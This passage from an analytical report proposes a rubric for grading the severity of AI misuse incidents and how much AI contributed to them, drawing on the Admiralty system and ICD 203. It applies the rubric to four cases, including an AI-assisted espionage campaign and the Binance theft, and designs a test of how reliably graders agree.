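INES also rates near misses. An event that releases no radiation can reach level 3 if enough safeguards fail, so the rating can reflect how close a plant came to an accident. The scale gives less detail about the most severe accidents. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated level 7, although Japan estimated at the time of the Fukushima accident that Chernobyl had released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

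**Cyberattacks.** The American scale, published in 2016, grades an incident partly by its likely consequences, so officials can grade it before any damage occurs. From level 3 upwards, an attack is "significant" and agencies coordinate their response. In the British NCSC's scale, introduced in 2018, category 4 covers both a serious impact on a medium-sized organisation and a considerable risk to a large one, so a threat to a large organisation can rank equally with actual harm to a smaller one. An attack on an individual such as Ruth would be in category 6.

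The most severe grade is level 5 on the American scale but category 1 on the British one, so a report of "a level 1 attack" that doesn't name the scale could refer to a minor event or a national emergency.

Rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) require financial companies to count incidents as one if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Suppose a software fault stops a bank's payments twice in four months. Each outage costs €60,000 and affects a different group of 60,000 clients. Neither outage crosses the thresholds of 100,000 clients and €100,000, but together they cross both.

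Adding up AI misuse would be much harder. A bank can see all its own outages, but a gang may use several companies' models, so no company sees the whole campaign. The total would also depend on what counts as a shared root cause. Gomez and colleagues would accept a technical fault, an AI capability or a context. If the ability to clone voices counts, a grader could combine every voice-cloning scam in the world into one incident, which would repeat the mistake behind the 80% ransomware figure.

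WHO member states must report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and new types of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread abroad and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must report the event within 24 hours of the assessment.

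Gomez and colleagues based their third criterion on this list. The list works well for smallpox because laboratories can identify the virus and nobody has caught it naturally since the 1970s, so even one case would be extraordinary. Help with a biological weapon is harder to identify because, as in Anthropic's biological cases, the same research can serve medicine or weapons. If companies had to report every conversation about such research, many reports would be about legitimate science. Limiting the duty to proven weapons work would produce very few reports, and most would come late.

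### Confirmed harm or early warning

The cost of a response helps to determine how strong a warning must be. Suppose responding costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the warning is true. If the probability that it is true is p, the response is worthwhile on average when:

**p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L**

If a warning describes a possible $10 million loss that a $20,000 investigation would prevent, the investigation is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 0.2% chance of being true. Taking a popular AI model offline to prevent the same loss might cost $5 million, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. A single threshold would be too high for the investigation or too low for the shutdown. The WHO's rules keep such decisions separate. A country first reports a suspicious outbreak, and the director-general later decides whether it is an emergency.

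Early reporting can give officials more reports than they can read. At a 0.2% threshold, as few as one report in 500 might be genuine. If companies filed 5,000 reports, officials might have to find ten real dangers among them, and could miss some they would have noticed in a shorter list. A confirmed-harm rule produces a short and reliable list, but only after people have been hurt.

Penalties also affect what companies report. The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists both early detection and accountability as aims of Article 73. Yet *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because companies that fear a fine have a reason not to report incidents. The US aviation regulator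 runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for workers including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

Reports of near misses are the hardest to compel, because often only the company knows one happened. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report them. International aviation rules call for investigating serious near misses to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. AI regulators could similarly protect companies that promptly report near misses, while still fining those that conceal actual harm.

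## A rubric for severity and counterfactual contribution, applied to four cases

Each published scheme covers only part of what a grader needs. The MIT scale measures harm but not AI's contribution to it, Anthropic's ARiES score combines the two in one number, and the American reporting laws leave out almost all harm below 50 serious casualties or $1 billion. A fuller rubric can reuse much of this work and draw on two tools from intelligence analysis: the Admiralty system for rating sources and claims, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for how US intelligence agencies express uncertainty.

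The grader starts by writing the claim in one sentence and stating what counts as one incident. "A gang used a cloned voice to take $12,000 from Ruth" is specific enough to grade, while "AI is fuelling a wave of fraud" is not. The grader then fills in nine fields:

| Field | What the grader records | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Source and claim | A letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility | Admiralty system |
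| AI attribution | How well the evidence supports the part that AI is said to have played | Levels proposed here |
| Realised harm | A level from 1 to 5 in each category, with the underlying figures | MIT scale |
| Potential harm | The level if the attempt had fully succeeded, and the chance of that | MIT levels; the chance is proposed here |
| Contribution | The share of the harm that depended on AI, against a named baseline | Research on marginal risk; levels proposed here |
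| Ease of repetition | Who else could do the same thing | Proposed here |
| Reversibility | What people can and cannot restore | Gomez and colleagues |
| Reporter's interests | What the reporter gains if the case looks bigger, and if it looks smaller | Adapted from ICD 203 |
| Review date | When to grade the case again, and what evidence would change a grade | ICD 203 for the evidence; the fixed date is proposed here |

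In an emergency, an official who needs an answer within hours can fill in the source, the attribution and the potential harm, mark the rest of the nine fields "unknown" and set a review for the following week. Printing the date beside every grade makes others less likely to repeat a provisional grade as final.

### The Admiralty system

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each piece of information a letter for its source and a number for its content:

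| Source reliability | Claim credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean "unknown" and are not the worst grades. Ruth had never reported a crime before, so she gets an F, however honest she is. Her claim that she wired $12,000 gets a 1 because the bank's records confirm it. Her claim that the gang cloned her grandson's voice gets a 6.

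Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, because a good source can pass on a false claim. The withdrawn ransomware paper, for example, is a B5 because MIT Sloan is usually reliable but the paper's claim that AI drove 80% of attacks was improbable. In practice, analysts mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they base their rating of the claim on their opinion of the source. The labels are also vague, since nobody has specified how often a "usually reliable" source must be right. In a 1970s study, US Army captains interpreted the codes in two different tasks, and about a third of their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent between tasks.

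Two changes would make the system more useful for AI incidents. The first is to rate a source separately for each subject. Anthropic can read its own logs but can't see inside a victim's network, so it might be a B on what Claude did and a C on what the hackers stole. The second is to give a 1 only when the confirming source has its own access to the evidence. By this test, the House committee's letter about the espionage campaign was not confirmation, because all its footnotes led back to Anthropic's report.

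### ICD 203 and the trouble with "moderate confidence"

Congress ordered US intelligence agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis in 2004, after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. ICD 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, revised it in 2015 and approved it again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties seven expressions to ranges of probability:

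| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions, assess other explanations and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds. Under these rules, an analyst reporting the 80% figure would have had to state the assumption behind it, which was that a gang that uses AI at all uses it in every attack.

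ICD 203 lets analysts state how likely an event is and how confident the evidence makes them in that judgement, but not in the same sentence. On the Binance theft, an analyst might write: "The thieves likely had another way in. We have low confidence in this judgement, because Binance holds most of the records."

This distinction has not worked well. In a paper written in 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that ICD 203 had never defined the confidence levels. Every agency put the most emphasis on the quality of its sources, but only some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The researchers also pointed out that probability and confidence are not fully separable. Weak evidence can't support near certainty, so it makes no sense to call an invasion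 almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgement.

A range avoids this problem because its width shows how good the evidence is. The grader gives the lowest and highest plausible levels, such as "1 to 3" for contribution, choosing them so that there is about an 80% chance that a fully informed investigator would pick a level within the range.

Critics say the confidence levels give a false sense of precision, and the same objection applies to ranges. Someone has to guess the endpoints, and a guess printed in a table can look like a measurement. But a grader who writes "likely" is also guessing, and that guess is harder to check later. If a grader gives ranges for 50 cases and later evidence falls outside half of them, readers can see that the grader was overconfident.

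When a range would cover nearly the whole scale, the grader should write "unknown" instead. Graders could come to use "unknown" as an easy way to avoid being wrong, which ODNI explicitly tells analysts not to do, so they should also name the missing record and whoever holds it.

### Anchors for attribution and contribution

The levels for AI attribution depend on who has seen what evidence. Each rating applies to a single claim about what AI did, such as "AI cloned the voice".

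| AI attribution | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Evidence shows that AI did not play the stated part | Ruth's cloned voice, if the accomplice confesses |
| Unknown | Nobody has alleged it or offered evidence either way | The gang's chatbot, before anyone examines its devices |
| 1: Alleged | Someone says so, but the only support is the outcome or the habits of similar criminals | Ruth's complaint |
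| 2: Indicated | Specific traces fit AI use, but another explanation is still plausible | A hacking group works unusually fast and makes odd mistakes |
| 3: Documented | Someone with direct access to logs, devices or software reports what they contain | Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign |
| 4: Corroborated | A second party with its own access confirms it, or outsiders examine the records | PromptLock, whose code ESET studied and whose makers at NYU came forward |

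PromptLock gets the highest level even though it harmed nobody. Attribution measures only how well people have established AI's role.

Contribution is the share of the harm that would not have happened at the baseline:

| Contribution | Share of harm | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | 0% | AI made no difference to the harm, the speed or the cost |
| 1: Slight | Up to 20% | The baseline would very probably have led to much the same harm, though AI may have saved time or money |
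| 2: Partial | 20–50% | The baseline would probably have been enough, but with a real chance of failure or of less harm |
| 3: Large | 50–80% | The baseline would probably have failed or led to much less harm |
| 4: Decisive | Over 80% | The person had almost no chance of causing this harm at the baseline |

These levels are meaningful only relative to a named baseline. The fraud that we compared with four baselines earlier would be "decisive" against working alone but only "slight" against using a rival's model. A company could truthfully publish "slight" and a campaigner "decisive", so both should state the baseline alongside the level.

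For a failed attempt, the grader applies the same levels to the potential harm and judges how much of the danger depended on AI.

### Harm, reversibility and repetition

The rubric grades realised harm on the five levels of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, from negligible to catastrophic. These levels contain value judgements. Level 3 covers both a loss of $1 million and the death of one person, so comparing levels across categories implicitly puts a price on a life.

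Any wording will involve judgements like these, but a grader can make them easy to see and change by grading each category separately and recording the underlying fact beside the grade, as in "financial 4 ($6.3 billion)". If a legislature thinks a $50 million theft from pensioners should be graded higher than the same theft from a bank, it can redraw the boundaries and regrade old cases from the recorded facts. The MIT team's current list of categories, which includes psychological harm, is a better starting point than the original ten.

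Potential harm needs a separate grade because it can be much greater than realised harm. Gomez and colleagues graded the realised harm from the exposed Moltbook database at 2 to 3, but thought it could have reached 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the database. The grader also records how likely the potential harm was, using ICD 203's expressions, so that a scheme with almost no chance of working does not rank beside one that police stopped at the last minute.

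Gomez and colleagues assess reversibility in four layers, in order: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. After a data theft, a company may pass the first three by shutting out the intruders, taking back its accounts and rebuilding its servers, but it can't pass the fourth because the thieves still know what they read.

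An incident scores 1 for ease of repetition if repeating it would take a state's resources or a weakness that has since been fixed, 2 if it would take a skilled team, 3 if one skilled person could do it, and 4 if anyone with a public tool could. The number of techniques an attacker used is a poor measure of how easily others could repeat the attack. The espionage group used 30 hacking techniques, but Guru and colleagues found that dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable range. The group stood out because its software let Claude link the steps of an attack, so a grader should ask who else could build or obtain such software.

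### Reporters who know the rubric

Once grades affect regulation or reputations, people who report incidents will try to influence them. A company that wants a low contribution grade can withhold the logs that would support a high one. Another company that benefits from alarm might publish only the logs that make its model look powerful. Treating "unknown" as zero would reward the first company, and treating it as the worst case would reward the second. Leaving the grade unknown and naming the company that holds the records gives neither company the grade it wanted.

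Reporters can also imitate good evidence. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), people graded invented intelligence reports with a rubric based on ICD 203. The graders complained of box-ticking, because a report could earn marks for including a feature even if the feature was poor. They also felt forced to give lower marks to writers who explained a probability incorrectly than to writers who gave no explanation. If an AI incident rubric gave marks for a section on limitations, companies would soon include one. The anchors above depend instead on who had access to the evidence, which is harder to fake, although two companies with a shared interest could still confirm each other's claims.

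The field for the reporter's interests should not change any other grade automatically. It only tells the grader which claims to check first.

### A profile or a total

The nine fields form a profile, but many users will want a single number, and there are good arguments for one. Guru and colleagues had 832 banned accounts to compare, and an investigator with a list that long can use a total to rank the files and decide which to open first. A total also lets a company follow one figure over time, as Guru and colleagues did when they reported the growing share of accounts at medium risk or above.

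Adding components also keeps a case visible when one of them is missing, but a profile does this equally well, since the grader can mark one field "unknown" and leave the others alone. The greater difficulty with totals is the weights. Take two of the invented cases from the start: the widower who lost $400,000 to a scam compound, and the teenager who defaced a chess club's website with an AI agent. The widower's case scores 2 for financial harm and 1 for contribution. The chess club's scores 1 for harm and 4 for contribution. If harm counts *w* times as much as contribution, the totals are:

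**widower = 2w + 1, chess club = w + 4**

The chess club ranks higher when *w* is below 3, and the widower ranks higher when it is above 3. The right value of *w* depends on whether the user cares more about victims or about early warning, so no evidence about either case can determine it. Readers can't tell from a published total which value the user chose.

Leaving the weights unstated does not help either. Marcoci and colleagues found that their graders had no guidance on how the criteria would be combined, and warned that each might apply their own weights. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) also asked whether to calculate an overall score at all with the agencies' own rating scale.

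An organisation can reasonably use total scores to sort its own queue of incidents, if it fixes the formula in advance and looks at the component scores before acting. Lawmakers should get the full profile of component scores. They can still compare years by the share of cases rated "large" or "decisive", though a change in how companies detect misuse could distort that share as much as it could a total.

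### From grades to a decision

The rule for acting on a warning compares pL, the probability of a loss times its size, with the cost C of a measure that prevents the whole loss. A measure that only takes away the AI prevents only the share that depended on AI, called *s* here, so the rule becomes:

**p × s × L > C**

Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange that holds $2 billion reads about the Binance theft and considers cutting its internal AI tools off from its engineers' devices. Its security staff put the chance of a similar theft in the next year at 1%, so pL is $20 million. The restriction would cost $5 million a year in lost work, so it is worthwhile if *s* is above 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. A "slight" contribution would not justify the restriction, a "large" one would, and a "partial" one might.

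The exchange could also limit how much money can leave its wallets in an hour. This would work whether or not the thieves used AI, so the exchange can decide on it without knowing *s*. Such measures are the safer choice when the contribution grade is unknown.

**Irreversible harm.** The $20 million figure for pL holds only if the exchange expects to recover none of the stolen money. If it expected to recover three-quarters, L would fall to $500 million and pL to $5 million, and the restriction would at best break even. Permanent harm can also justify spending more than pL. pL is an average, which is a good guide for someone who faces many small risks because gains and losses roughly balance over the years. It is a worse guide when a loss could bankrupt the exchange or kill someone, because later savings can't make up for that.

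**Waiting for evidence.** Suppose the exchange thinks there is a 40% chance that thieves can get in only by using AI tools, which would make *s* 100%, and a 60% chance that they could manage just as well without them, which would make *s* zero. An investigator's report due in a month will settle the question. The table shows the average gain over the year, compared with doing nothing.

| Choice | If starting is free | If starting costs $1 million |
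|---|---|---|
| Restrict the tools all year, whatever the report concludes | $3 million | $2 million |
| Wait a month, then restrict only if the report supports it | $5.5 million | $5.1 million |
| Restrict now, then lift the restriction if the report doesn't support it | $5.75 million | $4.75 million |

The first row is 0.4 × $20 million, minus $5 million. In the second, the exchange has a 40% chance of gaining $15 million a year, but only for eleven months. The third adds a month of protection at the start, worth a twelfth of $3 million. Acting at once is best if the exchange can undo the measure for free. If it can't recover the starting cost, waiting is better, because there is a 60% chance the money would be wasted.

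Waiting seems to do little harm here because the risk is spread evenly over the year. If other gangs were copying the method and half of the year's risk fell in the first month, acting at once would be better even with the starting cost. An irreversible loss also favors acting sooner, because it makes each month of delay more harmful.

Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions that together justify escalating a case before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The second condition is stricter than the decision rule, under which even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a measure that takes little effort. This stricter condition makes sense for international coordination, which takes a lot of officials' time, but it would be too strict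 for asking a company to preserve its logs.

### Four cases

The grades below use the evidence available in early December 2026. They are one grader's judgements, and nobody has tested them.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | 80% ransomware claim | Alleged ricin plot | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Claude did most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations | AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks | Suspects used AI to prepare a poisoning | Thieves used one of Binance's AI tools to steal about $6.3 billion |
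| **Source and claim** | B2 | B5 | C3 for the plot, C6 for AI's part | B2 |
| **AI attribution** | 3 | 1 for most gangs | 1 | 3 |
| **Realised harm** | Privacy 2–3, physical 1, financial unknown | Not gradable | Physical 1 | Financial 4 |
| **Potential harm** | 3–4 if every break-in had worked; very unlikely | Not gradable | Physical 3; chance unknown | Financial 4 or more |
| **Contribution** | 1–3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
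| **Baseline** | The group's own staff with ordinary scripts | None stated | The suspects' training and a search engine | Another route to the engineers' devices |
| **Ease of repetition** | 2–3 | Not gradable | Unknown | 1–2 |
| **Reversibility** | Systems can be restored, but not secrecy | Not gradable | Deaths would be permanent | Unclear how much money is recoverable |
| **Reporter's interests** | Publicity and influence on regulation; embarrassment over safeguards | One partner sells defences | Credit for stopping a serious plot | A new kind of attack is easier to excuse; a hijacked tool is embarrassing |
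| **Review date** | June 2027 | June 2027 | March 2027 | January 2027 |

The espionage campaign received the maximum ARiES score of 100, but its known harm is moderate. Anthropic's logs are good evidence of what Claude did. Claude's contribution could be anywhere from slight to large, because the group presumably had trained staff and nobody has published a comparison with its earlier work. The contribution would probably be lower if Claude were compared with a rival AI model instead of ordinary scripts.

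Most of the ransomware column is empty because the claim is a statistic about thousands of attacks. The attacks did real damage, but the paper gives a grader no way to connect any of it to AI. Funksec, the only gang for which the paper cited research describing AI use, might reach level 2 for attribution, but that grade would describe the gang and not each attack.

Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed AI's role in it. Here the case stays open, with a low attribution grade and a potential harm of 3. The decision rule supports keeping it open because examining the suspects' devices is a small burden compared with even a small chance of deaths. The rule would not support new restrictions on AI models, because *s* is unknown.

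The Binance theft has by far the largest realised harm of the four cases, but AI's contribution to it is among the least certain. A legislator could cite it as proof that thefts from exchanges can be enormous, but showing what AI adds to such thefts would require records that Binance has not published.

Different evidence would change different grades:

| New evidence | Effect on the grades |
|---|---|
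| A victim of the espionage campaign publishes records that match Anthropic's account | Attribution rises from 3 to 4, and credibility improves from 2 to 1 |
| Investigators find that the same group worked just as fast before it used AI | Contribution narrows from 1–3 to 0–1 |
| A random sample of 2024 ransomware cases shows AI use in most of them | Credibility improves from 5 to 2 or 3; contribution stays unknown |
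| The ricin suspects' devices show no use of AI | Attribution becomes "contradicted"; potential harm stays at 3 |
| The devices show that AI corrected a mistake the suspects could not have found themselves | Attribution rises to 3, and contribution to between 2 and 4 |
| Binance's records show a second working route to the engineers' devices | Contribution becomes 1 |
| The records show that every other route had failed | Contribution becomes 3–4 |
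| A court confirms that North Korea carried out the Binance theft | None, since this concerns actor attribution |

If the ricin suspects never used AI, the case would not count as an AI misuse incident, but the plot would be just as dangerous. Similarly, widespread AI use in ransomware would make the 80% figure more believable, but it would not show that any victim would have escaped attack if the attackers had not used AI.

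### A test that the rubric could fail

Different graders can reach different results with the same rubric, even if it looks sensible. The experiment by Marcoci and colleagues is a good model for testing this. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays had two hours of training and then independently graded 64 reports. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). It was 0.37 for a single grader, which is conventionally "poor". It was 0.61 for the average of three graders and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen.

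A standard formula predicts how agreement improves when *n* graders, each with reliability *r*, average their scores:

**reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

With *r* at 0.366, the average of six graders' scores should have a reliability of about 0.78, and the measured value was 0.77. Removing one badly worded criterion about the use of visual information improved reliability almost as much as doubling the graders from three to six. The rubric's designers should therefore measure the reliability of each field separately and rewrite or drop the unreliable ones. Averaging also hides disagreement. Grades of 1, 1 and 4 average to 2, which no grader chose, so a panel should publish the spread as well as the average.

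For AI misuse, 30 graders could each read the same 60 case files without discussing them. Half would use the rubric, and the other half would simply rate severity and contribution from 1 to 5, without anchors. Twenty of the files would describe older cases that investigators have since resolved, with names and places disguised and all later evidence removed. Another ten would come in two versions, identical except for the name of the reporter, and each grader would see only one version. Before anyone starts, the organisers would publish the results that count as failure:

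| What the organisers check | The rubric fails if |
|---|---|
| Agreement in each field | Weighted kappa is below 0.4, not far above the 0.31 that MIT's two experts reached on severity |
| The value of the anchors | Graders without anchors agree just as closely |
| Use of "unknown" | Graders often choose it when the file contains the evidence they need |
| The 80% ranges | The panel's ranges contain the later findings in 12 or fewer of the 20 resolved cases |
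| The reporter's name | Changing it shifts the grades for harm or contribution |

The organisers should count agreement on "unknown" separately, because kappa requires ordered grades and "unknown" has no place on the 0 to 4 scale. Otherwise, graders who marked everything "unknown" could appear to agree perfectly. If the 80% ranges are accurate, about 16 of the 20 should contain the later findings, and 12 or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. The organisers must also check how wide the ranges are, since a range of "0 to 4" would contain any later finding.

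Resolved cases can show whether graders were right about attribution and harm, but not about contribution, because nobody can rerun a real theft without the AI. To test contribution grades, the organisers could stage break-ins on a closed practice network, with each hacker attempting similar targets with and without AI. They would give the graders only the records of the break-ins done with AI, then compare the contribution grades with the same hackers' results without it.
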